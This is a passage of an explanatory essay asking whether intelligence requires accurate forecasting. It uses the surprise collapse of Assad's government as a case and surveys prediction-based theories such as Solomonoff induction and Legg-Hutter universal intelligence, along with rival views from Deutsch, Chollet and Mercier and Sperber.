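# Predicting and explaining: does intelligence require accurate forecasts, in people and in AI?

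## What is being claimed, and what do its words mean?

Public events often surprise people, who then explain them with little trouble. The fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 is a well-documented case. Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what this gap between prediction and explanation shows about intelligence.

On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist armed group from north-western Syria, opened an offensive alongside Turkish-backed factions. On 8 December the rebels toppled President Bashar al-Assad, who fled to Moscow. That ended 54 years of Assad family rule, according to International IDEA's *Syrian Arab Republic* (2024).

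Two days before Assad fell, an expert comment from Chatham House, *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024), described the route the rebels might take through Hama and Homs to Damascus. It said this would be "quite a feat" and judged another ceasefire "the most likely outcome". On Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, 29 forecasters gave a 70% chance on 5 and 6 December that Assad would still be president at the end of the year (*Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?*, 2024; the question allowed bots). In Engelsberg Ideas' *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise*, Alexander Bick, director for Syria at the US National Security Council from 2014 to 2016, cites reports that even the leaders of the rebel group HTS did not expect to advance so far or so fast.

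Explanations for the collapse of Syria's Assad regime came quickly. By 10 December, the Middle East scholar Sayigh (2024) had described a "deluge of well-informed and credible commentary" on its causes in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*. Analysts pointed to soldiers' miserable pay and food, the transfer of tens of thousands of troops to the reserves, officers who commanded from the rear, and allies in Moscow, Tehran and Beirut who had troubles of their own. Three days later, Dzulhisham (2024) wrote in *Explaining the Collapse of Syria’s Assad Regime* that the event had "surprised the international community". One official would not use the word "surprised", according to the Washington Examiner's *Warning signs were there that Assad’s grip in Syria was faltering*.

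Bick was more candid, admitting that he had shared the common assumption that things would end in Assad's favour. He also recalled that in 2011 a US envoy had called Assad "the equivalent of a dead man walking", and that five years later many experts thought Assad had won the war. Observers had underestimated first Assad and then his enemies.

In a 1972 lecture, the psychologist Amos Tversky said that people cannot predict what will happen, yet afterwards they explain it with great confidence, even though they have learned nothing new except the outcome. First Things' *Imposing Order* quotes the lecture from Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project*. Tversky considered this a flaw in reasoning. It makes the world look more certain than it is, and it leads people to blame their own limited intelligence for failing to predict events, when the failure may be due to the world's uncertainty.

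### The argument in five steps

Some people instead draw a lesson about intelligence itself. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from claims that people tend to make one or two at a time.

1. People are intelligent. They are the standard example, and a definition that left them out would have missed what the word means.
2. People forecast public events poorly.
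3. People explain outcomes well once they know them.
4. So intelligence need not consist in accurate prediction.
5. So a human-like AI may forecast poorly too.

Steps 1 and 2 contain most of the argument's logic. If something is intelligent but forecasts badly, good forecasting cannot be a condition of being intelligent. Step 3 proposes that intelligence is instead the ability to make sense of what has happened. That only helps if explaining and predicting are separate abilities, and many people treat them as one. The philosophy paper *Knowing mental states* points out an awkward consequence of that view, which is that anyone who predicted what a person was about to do would, at that moment, also have an explanation of it. Everyday life seems to supply exceptions. Someone whose neighbour leaves the house at eight each morning can easily predict it, yet may not know the reason for years.

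The wording of step 4 is deliberately weak. "Need not consist in" allows that accurate prediction may be one sign of intelligence among several, or that more intelligent people may forecast better than others. The step also has less force against theories on which intelligence comes in degrees. Someone who holds such a theory can accept that people are intelligent and forecast badly, and reply that they would be more intelligent if they forecast well. "Poorly" in step 2 needs a standard, because forecasting poorly compared with perfect foresight is very different from forecasting poorly compared with the best human forecasters or with a coin flip.

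People read the "may" in step 5 in two ways. On the modest reading, a machine, like a person, can be intelligent and still forecast badly. On the bolder reading, we should expect a human-like AI to forecast badly because people do. The bolder claim needs an extra premise about what the machine inherits from people.

Two recent essays defend something close to step 4. The blog post *Intelligence Is Not Prediction* starts from decisions that change the situation they are meant to address. Whether a government should put more money into education or welfare depends on what would happen next, which depends partly on the decision. On this view, being smarter helps a person reason about such a system but doesn't let them predict where it will end up. The post adds that companies shape much of the world by trying things and adjusting, with little attempt at rigorous prediction.

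Lindy Newsletter's *Predicting the Future* goes further and proposes a replacement definition: intelligence "isn't predicting the future. It is not being harmed by it." The article rejects the view, which it attributes to Elon Musk, that intelligence means predicting the future, and it uses Croesus, king of Lydia, as a cautionary tale. The oracle at Delphi told him that a great empire would fall if he crossed the river Halys. He crossed it and lost his own empire. An obvious difficulty with the proposal is that avoiding harm often takes some foresight. A Damascus shopkeeper who kept savings abroad did not need to know the date of Assad's fall, but did need to think that something like it could happen.

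### Words for what people know, and when

Ordinary usage blurs several activities, which the Syrian case helps to distinguish. A *prediction* is a claim about something that whoever makes it has not yet observed, whether it lies a moment or a decade ahead. The expert who thought a ceasefire was the most likely outcome made a prediction, and so does a driver who brakes because she expects the car in front to stop.

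*Forecasting* is narrower than prediction. It means giving explicit, checkable probabilities for future events in the world, usually days to years ahead. For example, the Metaculus crowd put a 70% probability on Assad's survival to the end of the year. New Savanna (2025), a blog, quotes a superforecaster (a person with a record of top-ranked accuracy in forecasting tournaments) who instead reserves "prediction" for the guesswork of pundits and "forecasting" for careful work with past frequencies. This report uses "prediction" in a broader sense that includes all forecasts, though most predictions are not forecasts.

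*Retrodiction* infers an unobserved past event or cause from present evidence. Sayigh's article, for example, takes up a remark by the Syrian journalist Hassan Hassan that Assad still had loyal troops who could have held Damascus for a while, and that somebody must have decided not to use them. Outsiders did not know who had made that decision or why. Sayigh inferred an answer from what had happened in Egypt, Libya, Algeria and Sudan, where armies dropped presidents who could no longer bring in foreign support or shield them from sanctions. Memoirs and archives could still prove Sayigh wrong, so retrodiction carries much the same risk as prediction.

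*Postdiction* is guessing something already settled but still hidden from the guesser. For example, a hiker who has had no news since 5 December might find a newspaper from the 9th with the last word of its headline torn off. The word is already settled, but the hiker has to guess it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by guessing the next piece of text that people have already written. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an interview in which a physics student questions a professor. The professor's answer is already on the page, and guessing it well takes some physics. Some writers use "retrodiction" and "postdiction" interchangeably, but the hiker is guessing a word and doesn't need to work out a cause.

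An *explanation after the fact* is an account of why an outcome occurred, given by someone who already knows the outcome. Sayigh's remarks on pay, corruption and morale are an example, since Sayigh, unlike the forecasters, knew that the army had crumbled and was looking for reasons. One article can combine several of these activities. On 6 December the Chatham House author explained the loss of Aleppo ("In retrospect, Assad's position was weaker than assumed") and in the same comment predicted a ceasefire.

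### Two senses of "prediction"

The word "predict" has two senses that are easy to confuse in this argument. It can mean anticipating the next moment, such as the next sound, the next word or the feel of the next step, or it can mean saying months ahead how a war or an election will turn out. A rebel driver on the road to Damascus would have been very good at the first kind of prediction, steering round holes and finishing comrades' sentences, while having no idea that the Syrian government would be gone within the week.

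Writers who tie intelligence to prediction often mean moment-to-moment prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly guessing its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. The post compares this with a language model guessing the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Someone who meets a tiger has to know that tigers pounce to anticipate what comes next, so this kind of guessing can build up a good deal of knowledge. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, likewise describe accurate prediction as helping an organism control its body and surroundings under uncertainty, and say that it is "not only about forecasting the future".

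Others count both kinds of prediction. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, groups predicting the colour of the sky outside the window, the next word on a webpage and the next street sign with the stock market's pricing of companies. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, distinguishes "reactive" prediction, an immediate response to a stimulus, such as seeing that an approaching car will hit you, from "spontaneous" prediction, which works over longer periods without an outside trigger, as in planning or forming a hypothesis. Chen's definition of intelligence includes both.

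Step 2 of the argument is about forecasting, and the evidence for it is people's record on wars, elections and similar events. Step 4 is about prediction in general. If step 4 means only that intelligence need not consist in forecasting public events, it follows fairly directly from the earlier steps. If it means that intelligence has nothing essential to do with anticipating anything, then failed forecasts about Syria are weak evidence, since the same people were correctly anticipating thousands of small things every hour. A defender could still argue that forecasting and everyday anticipation are the same ability on different scales, so long-range failures do count. That requires an argument about how minds work, which the five steps don't include.

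### Scoring a forecast

The claim that people forecast "poorly" requires a measure, usually the *Brier score*. This is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

| Stated probability | If the event happens | If it does not |
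|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything therefore always scores 0.25, which makes that score a useful baseline for knowing nothing. The Metaculus crowd gave 70% to something that did not happen and scored 0.49, nearly twice as bad. A crowd on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, did much better. *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (rjfmgy, 2024) offered four possible periods for his exit, and 64 forecasters finished with 80% on the earliest, before 2 April 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no question about that period, their forecast scores 0.04. Their task was easier, because their window was three months longer and their question closed on 7 December, a day later, in a week when a day mattered a great deal.

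The Brier score squares errors so that honest forecasts score best. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and a different rule scored forecasters by the probability they had put on whatever happened. A forecaster who said 80% would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one who claimed certainty would average 0.80, so the rule would reward overconfidence. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. For the 80% event, the forecaster who says 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, and the one who claims certainty has 0.20. The second term, 0.16 here, remains however good the forecaster is.

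*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Assad's fall does not show that the Metaculus crowd was badly calibrated, because events with a 30% chance do happen and calibration cannot be judged from one question. Calibration alone also does not make a forecast useful. If three governments in a hundred fell each year, a forecaster who gave every country a 3% chance every year would be well calibrated but would not help anyone identify which three would fall.

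That 3% would be a *base rate*, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, ignoring the details of the particular case. Careful forecasters start with it and adjust for those details. The hard part is choosing which kind of event to count. Sayigh's four armies that abandoned their presidents are a natural comparison for Syria, but a forecaster in November 2024 would also have had to count the armies that stayed loyal, including Assad's own in 2011 and 2012.

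### What "human-like" might mean

"Human-like AI" in step 5 can mean at least three things, and the meaning of the step depends on which is intended. Suppose that on 6 December 2024 somebody had asked a human-like AI whether Assad would still be president at the end of the month.

The phrase may describe an AI whose inner workings resemble a person's. Astral Codex Ten makes this kind of comparison, arguing that learning by prediction shaped both brains and language models and left strange internal structures in each. If people misjudged Syria because of how the brain handles evidence, a machine that handled evidence the same way would probably misjudge it too. But the resemblance has little to do with the mistake if people made it because nobody outside the Syrian high command could know what the army would do.

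"Human-like" may instead describe an AI with a human range of abilities. Scientific American used the word this way when reporting on Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, and on the ARC-AGI tests, which measure progress toward "humanlike" general intelligence. Such an AI should be able to do whatever people can, including forecasting. Saying 70% on Assad would have been good enough, and saying 20% would not have made the AI any less human-like, because matching a person's range sets a minimum for each ability but no maximum.

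"Humanlike" may also describe an AI that imitates human behaviour. Chinese plans for rules on "humanlike" AI seem closer to this sense, since Scientific American reported that they stress user safety and societal values, concerns that fit machines people might treat as companions. An AI that faithfully imitated the Metaculus crowd would have had to answer about 70%, even if it could have worked out a better number. Poor forecasting is then part of the specification, so the bolder reading of step 5 is nearly true by definition, at least for an AI that imitates ordinary forecasters.

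*If Anyone Builds It* defines intelligence as predicting events and "steering" them toward a goal, whatever machinery does it, and asks readers not to take the term to mean "artificial human-ishness". Someone who accepts this definition can grant that an AI resembling people might forecast badly and still hold that an AI need not resemble people to be intelligent.

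## Why do many theories define intelligence by prediction, and what do critics propose instead?

Many theories tie intelligence to prediction because people learn from the past largely to decide what to do next, and choosing well means guessing what would follow from each option. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that a model matters to a decision-maker only for its predictions. They also count undiscovered past events among "future observations", since the predictor has yet to see them.

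Their article explains a scheme that Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. No real machine can fully carry it out, but much of the mathematical work on intelligence starts from it.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in any sequence of data, whether numbers, letters or weather reports. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data.

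1. Fix a general-purpose computer and consider every program that could run on it.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
4. For each possible next item, add up the weights of the surviving programs that would print it, and divide by the total weight of all the survivors. The result is the probability of that item.

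*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses a question like those in intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Suppose that only three programs fit the data, with the invented lengths below.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next number | Probability |
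|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the position | 5 bits | 1/32 | 10 | 8/11, about 73% |
| Print 2, 4, 6, 8 over and over | 7 bits | 1/128 | 2 | 2/11, about 18% |
| Work out the long formula | 8 bits | 1/256 | 58 | 1/11, about 9% |

If the next number is 10, the two longer programs are ruled out and the predictor's next forecast is 12. In the full scheme, infinitely many programs always fit the data, including some that behave normally for a million steps and then do something odd, so the forecast is never completely certain.

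Rathmanner and Hutter derive the halving rule from treating all strings of code equally. Suppose every string of eight bits is equally likely. The eight-bit program is one such string. The seven-bit program still works with either a 0 or a 1 added to the end, so it covers two strings, and the five-bit program covers eight. These counts give the proportions 8, 2 and 1 in the table. Equivalently, a program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

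The scheme keeps every explanation that fits the data, as Epicurus recommended, and gives more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of the razor to define intelligence. The coin-tossing derivation partly answers this objection, because the preference for simplicity follows from an even-handed starting point. But a critic can still ask why being even-handed about code should help us learn anything about the world.

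Solomonoff induction is attractive because its expected total prediction error is bounded. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities of the process generating the data. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. The expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total error is therefore at most about 693, however long the sequence runs, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

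The bound excludes the part of a Brier score that comes from the uncertainty of the process itself. For example, a Solomonoff predictor given a sequence of fair coin flips learns to predict heads with 50% probability, but it still scores 0.25 on each flip.

The guarantee depends on two large assumptions. The first is that a computer program could generate the world, or at least compute its probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption is safe, because every physical system we know of seems to meet it. The second is unlimited computing power, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A real machine can only approximate the sum from below, with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

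The choice of computer also affects the length of the shortest program, but by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), citing earlier work by Leike and Hutter, points out that a bad enough choice of computer makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

### Why good prediction is good compression

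If a predictor gives an outcome probability *p*, an efficient code takes −log₂ *p* bits to record it. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/4 takes two, because the code gives shorter codewords to more probable outcomes. In the number puzzle, a 10 would take 0.46 bits, a 2 would take 2.46 and a 58 would take 3.46.

Code lengths add up over a sequence because the probabilities multiply. If 900 of a town's last 1,000 days were dry, recording each day as a 0 or 1 takes 1,000 bits. A code based on a forecast of "90% dry" every day uses about 0.15 bits for each dry day and 3.32 for each wet one, or about 469 bits in total. A forecaster who also used a barometer to tell which days were likely to be wet could shrink the file further. Conversely, a code that uses L bits for a sequence in effect assigns that sequence a probability of 2 to the minus L. So a better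 predictor can be turned into a better compressor, and vice versa.

Text compression gives prediction theorists a test that anyone can run. Legg and Hutter describe Matthew Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a test of how well it compresses text. When they wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1 because they also use their knowledge of the world and of how arguments are structured. Legg and Hutter note the objection that a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world, but this knowledge wouldn't help much in compressing an encyclopedia.

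Developers train language models on the same quantity, usually called "log loss". The website If Anyone Builds It mentions an advantage that logarithms have over other ways of scoring forecasts. If someone has to predict whether the sky will be blue and whether the ground will be wet, their logarithmic score is the same whether they treat this as one question with four possible answers or as two questions in a row. The Brier score lacks this property.

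### From predicting to achieving goals

Many people would find it odd to call a perfect predictor intelligent if it never did anything. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition mathematically.

In their set-up an agent (anything that chooses actions) and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. Rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. Writing V for the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, the agent's universal intelligence is

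Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Simple environments count for more, as simple programs do in Solomonoff's scheme. Deep Blue, the chess computer, earns a high V in chess and almost nothing elsewhere, so its score is tiny.

The formula doesn't reward prediction directly, but most rewards are hard to get without it. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that looks only one move ahead rests forever, while one that looks two moves ahead climbs so that it can slide. They also describe an environment where prediction is unnecessary. It is very complicated, and the agent has little hope of predicting what it will observe next, but every action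 earns the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds.

In a third example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" for each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but on that round, unknown to the player, yes means getting shot. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. On their account, a prediction can be intelligent even if it proves disastrously wrong, so expecting Assad to stay in power through December 2024 could have been intelligent too.

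The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed earlier. It considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, calculates the expected future reward of every course of action, and chooses the best. AIXI is roughly Solomonoff's predictor combined with a planner, and no computer can run it.

Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well people would score on their measure. Human brains are good at processing input from human senses, but in arbitrary environments some simple learning algorithms might do as well as people.

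### Predictive brains

Predictive processing is a theory about how brains work. As Poth and colleagues describe it, the brain has a layered model of the causes of its sensory input. Each layer predicts the activity in the layer below, and the lower layer sends back only the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Higher layers represent large, slow-changing things, and lower layers represent small, fast-changing ones. The brain gives more weight to errors from signals it treats as reliable. It can reduce an error by changing its model or by changing the world. For example, if a mammal's temperature drops below its set point, shivering removes the error.

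Critics of the theory ask why an animal that minimizes surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. Defenders reply that animals have built-in expectations of being warm and fed, so hunger in the dark room is a prediction error. The reply works, but it changes what "prediction" means. The animal acts to make its expectation of being fed come true, so that expectation is closer to a thermostat setting than to a forecast.

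The computer designer Jeff Hawkins and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee put prediction at the centre of intelligence in their book *On Intelligence* (2004). Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, stores sequences and constantly uses them to predict what will come next. If somebody changed the weight of your front door while you were out, you would notice as soon as you pushed it, even though you weren't thinking about the door. Hawkins concludes that your brain must have been predicting how it would feel.

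Poth and colleagues agree that prediction matters, but they think theorists have neglected accuracy. They divide it into trueness, how close the average guess is to the right value, and precision, how tightly the guesses cluster. On their view, an intelligent animal also carries accurate predictions from one setting to another. For example, a New Caledonian crow that uses a tool to get grubs out of wood can bend a wire into a hook to reach food in a laboratory. They also treat intelligence as relative to an animal's surroundings, because these determine which errors are harmful. A foraging animal has to be right about where the food is, and quickly enough to beat its competitors.

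Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, co-wrote a paper that calls the ability to predict "the essence of intelligence" (quoted by Poth and colleagues). In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that almost no AI system that takes actions can predict their results, and said that this was a bad way to choose actions. His claim about current systems is debatable, because AI agents already finish long software projects. Like Legg and Hutter, he assumes that anyone who acts needs to know what the action will lead to.

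That does not require detailed foresight. In a fluid dynamics example from LeCun and Manyika (2026), an engineer may need only the lift and drag on a body and can leave out the detailed motion of the fluid. The Damascus shopkeeper who kept savings abroad did not need a detailed forecast either.

Chen compares six definitions of intelligence to find one that fits both people and AI. They define it as IQ scores, solving complex problems, collecting rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently or predicting. Chen judges each by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific definition to stay close to the everyday meaning, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. Many intelligence tests already require people to predict, such as by supplying the missing shape in a pattern. Chen rates prediction highly for simplicity and for its promise of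 further discoveries, but lower for exactness, because people usually predict in comparisons, such as a better harvest than last year, while AI systems give numbers.

Defining intelligence as prediction alone fits the everyday meaning of the word less well. If intelligence were only prediction, two people who both predict rain would be equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and so would a weather-forecasting program that predicted just as well. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Benefiting from a prediction includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good each resulting situation would be.

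Chen then concedes that someone whose predictions are not very accurate, but who is unusually good at thinking of useful things to do, would still count as highly intelligent. This conflicts with the word "accurately" in the definition. Another weakness is that observers may disagree about what counts as a benefit. In Chen's example, an animal licking its wounds looks clever to someone who thinks licking speeds healing and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection.

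### What critics propose instead

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that in everyday life "smarter people tend to be better at prediction". In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he objects to extending this to minds far beyond ours. Such a mind might not experience time as a line from past to future, so prediction might matter less to it than concepts we do not have. He also suggests that seeking rewards may be a habit of minds that developed under scarcity. Goertzel quotes a comment by Mahoney that evolution, humanity as a whole and the internet already exceed a single brain in knowledge and computing power, and that their intelligence does not seem to come from prediction.

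Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative. The obvious reply is that any mind that acts to bring something about must connect the action with its result, however it experiences time. And if humanity as a whole does not predict, that might be a reason to hesitate before calling it a mind. Goertzel's other objection, that Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories "have little to say about human intelligence", is harder to dismiss because the five-step argument is about human intelligence.

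#### Creating good explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations sets people apart. Habaraduwa (2024) applies his standard for good explanations to AI in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its parts would spoil it. The Greeks explained winter by a marriage contract that took the goddess Demeter's daughter to Hades. Any other god or contract would have worked equally well, so the story is a bad explanation. The modern account of the seasons is hard to vary because changing the tilt of the Earth's axis in it would make it predict the wrong seasons.

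Habaraduwa uses astronomy to distinguish prediction from explanation. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed the asteroid Ceres 22 times before losing it in the glare of the Sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an orbit to the observations and worked out where Ceres would reappear. Habaraduwa counts this as prediction without explanation, and credits Kepler, whose laws Gauss used, with explaining planetary motion. Good explanations also apply to cases nobody has seen. General relativity implied black holes before anyone had observed one, and astronomers expect the Sun to die although nobody has watched it happen.

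All of these examples are predictions, so perhaps a hard-to-vary explanation is simply one that predicts well in new places. Solomonoff's scheme already gives little weight to stories like the Demeter one, because a program that merely lists the data is long. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch answers this objection by imagining an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict whether it would fly, but it couldn't design one.

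That answer is good only when computing is limited. With unlimited computing, one could ask the oracle about every possible design and build the best. Otherwise there are far too many designs to try, and an explanation of why the last one failed shows where to look next. Deutsch's definition is therefore most convincing for minds with limited computing, like ours. Whether a good explanation must also support predictions is a separate dispute.

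#### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task shows little about intelligence by itself, since a designer can produce skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of experience. His ARC puzzles are meant to test this. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

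AI systems matched people on the first set by using a lot of computing power. The organisers then released a second set and, as Poth and colleagues report, limited how much computing power entrants could use. The result on the first set counts against treating the puzzles as a permanent dividing line between people and AI, but not against Chollet's definition, which any system could meet.

Chen objects that learning efficiently is just improving one's predictions quickly, which would make Chollet's definition an indirect prediction theory. That may be right, but Chollet's definition still shifts attention from accuracy to improvement. A political analyst sees only a few governments collapse in a career. By Chollet's standard, a fair test would measure how much the analyst learned from each one, and a low overall hit rate would not settle how intelligent the analyst is. LeCun has moved in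 a similar direction. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) question whether people are really general and define their goal as an AI that can learn to beat people at anything important that people do.

#### Thinking with theories

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people think by forming theories about causes, while AI makes predictions from past data. They compare how much language each learns from. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words by age five. A large language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading non-stop at 150 words a minute more than 164,000 years. So children don't learn language mainly by collecting statistics on that scale.

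Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In the 1890s, a prediction based only on data would have been that people could not fly in machines heavier than air, because every attempt had failed. The Wright brothers believed they could, though the record did not support it, and this belief guided their choice of experiments. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and data a "data-belief asymmetry" and think new knowledge depends on it.

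Felin and Holweg's claim that AI cannot produce genuine novelty looks weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Their argument about the Wright brothers holds up better, although it counts less against prediction than the paper's title suggests. The Wrights' idea counted as a theory because it let them predict what a differently shaped wing would do, which they could not have learned from data on past failures. The argument therefore counts only against prediction that extrapolates from past data.

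#### Predicting and steering

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines intelligence as prediction plus steering toward chosen outcomes. It separates the two because they behave differently as minds improve. Excellent predictors with the same information will come to agree, since there is only one reality to check against, but excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will still aim for different results.

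Aesop's fox mixes up steering and prediction. When it can't reach the grapes, it decides they were sour anyway, so its failure at steering distorts its prediction. The site's theoretical support is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a consistent ranking of what it wants.

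Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that real minds do not divide neatly into a part that predicts and a part that steers. Someone who wants better predictions about physics has to plan experiments, build apparatus and notice when the magnets are too weak. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the division describes the work and does not imply separate components. By the same reasoning, the definition includes the stock market and a chess program, which steers the position on the board. People who feel that a market is not intelligent will think the definition too broad, and the site's reply is that they may use the word differently.

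#### Justifying oneself to others

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reason, by which they mean giving and weighing reasons, evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others and judge other people's justifications. This would explain why people easily find arguments for their own side but examine other people's more strictly, and why they often reason better in groups. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, about one person in ten succeeds alone, while groups that discuss it do much better.

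Of the rival theories, this one fits the Syrian case most closely. A faculty built for justification should explain outcomes fluently after the fact, and it need not predict them well. However, the theory covers too little to define intelligence. Mercier and Sperber leave most everyday inference to intuition, which constantly anticipates things. Justification also needs some connection with the truth, because people would stop listening to reasons that regularly misled them. A defender can answer that listeners provide this connection by arguing back, so a person may reason badly alone while a group reasons well.

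### Do these theories require good election forecasts?

Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply to a mind with a human-sized supply of computing that reads the newspapers and gives a probability for an election six months away, because such a mind cannot run the scheme. Even if it could, the guarantee would not help much with elections. A world complicated enough to contain elections needs a long program. If the shortest one had a million bits, the bound would allow a total error of about 693,000. A yes-or-no prediction made with complete certainty adds 2 to the total when the opposite outcome was certain, so the ideal predictor could make more than 340,000 such mistakes without breaking the bound. It would probably do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for elections or any other chosen subject.

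Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens to the guarantee when a predictor only approximates the ideal, as any real one must. The extra error is small when averaged over all environments in proportion to their weights, but it can be enormous in a single rare environment. Their proof uses a history of events that the ideal predictor considers very unlikely. Suppose that history has a probability of one in a million, and an approximate predictor answers 50% to each of the next 1,000 yes-or-no questions. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the predictor's average loss, so training hardly corrects it. But if that history does occur, and the ideal predictor would have known the answers, the error comes to 500. Li and Teng suggest this is one reason language models can do very well on benchmarks but badly in rare situations. The sudden collapse of a long-lived government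 may be one such situation.

The Legg–Hutter measure requires even less. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so an agent could fail completely at something as complicated as electoral politics and its score would barely drop. The measure also counts only rewards, and most voters gain little from an accurate forecast.

Legg and Hutter leave limits on computing out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real mind has such limits, there is no need to mention them, and if some future machine had none, it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. Other definitions they list include limits. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. By that standard, spending weeks on an election forecast that will change nothing could be a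 mistake.

*Predictive representations* (2024) similarly argues that a system with a full model of the world could answer almost any question about the future, given enough time. A system that has to act quickly can't work out arbitrarily complicated answers, so designers and brains must choose what to predict and how far ahead. *Living Together* (2017) says that intelligence requires prediction, but that we never have all the data or a correct model, and rarely have the computing power to finish in time. Predictive processing requires only that the brain reduce its sensory prediction errors on average over the long run, so a voter's brain can do this even if the voter gets an election wrong.

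The definitions given by Chen and by Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to requiring good election forecasts. Both cover long-range prediction, so if two minds are otherwise alike, the one that forecasts elections better is more intelligent. Neither sets a minimum that a mind must reach to count as intelligent at all. Both limit how far scarce computing can excuse poor forecasts. If one person regularly forecasts elections better than another who reads the same newspapers and spends the same hours on them, the weaker forecaster is missing something that a human brain can find, and on these definitions that counts against them.

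## How well do people forecast?

Poor forecasts count against people only if someone or something else could have done better with the same information. Psychologists have been making this comparison since the 1950s, first between people and formulas.

### Judgment against formulas

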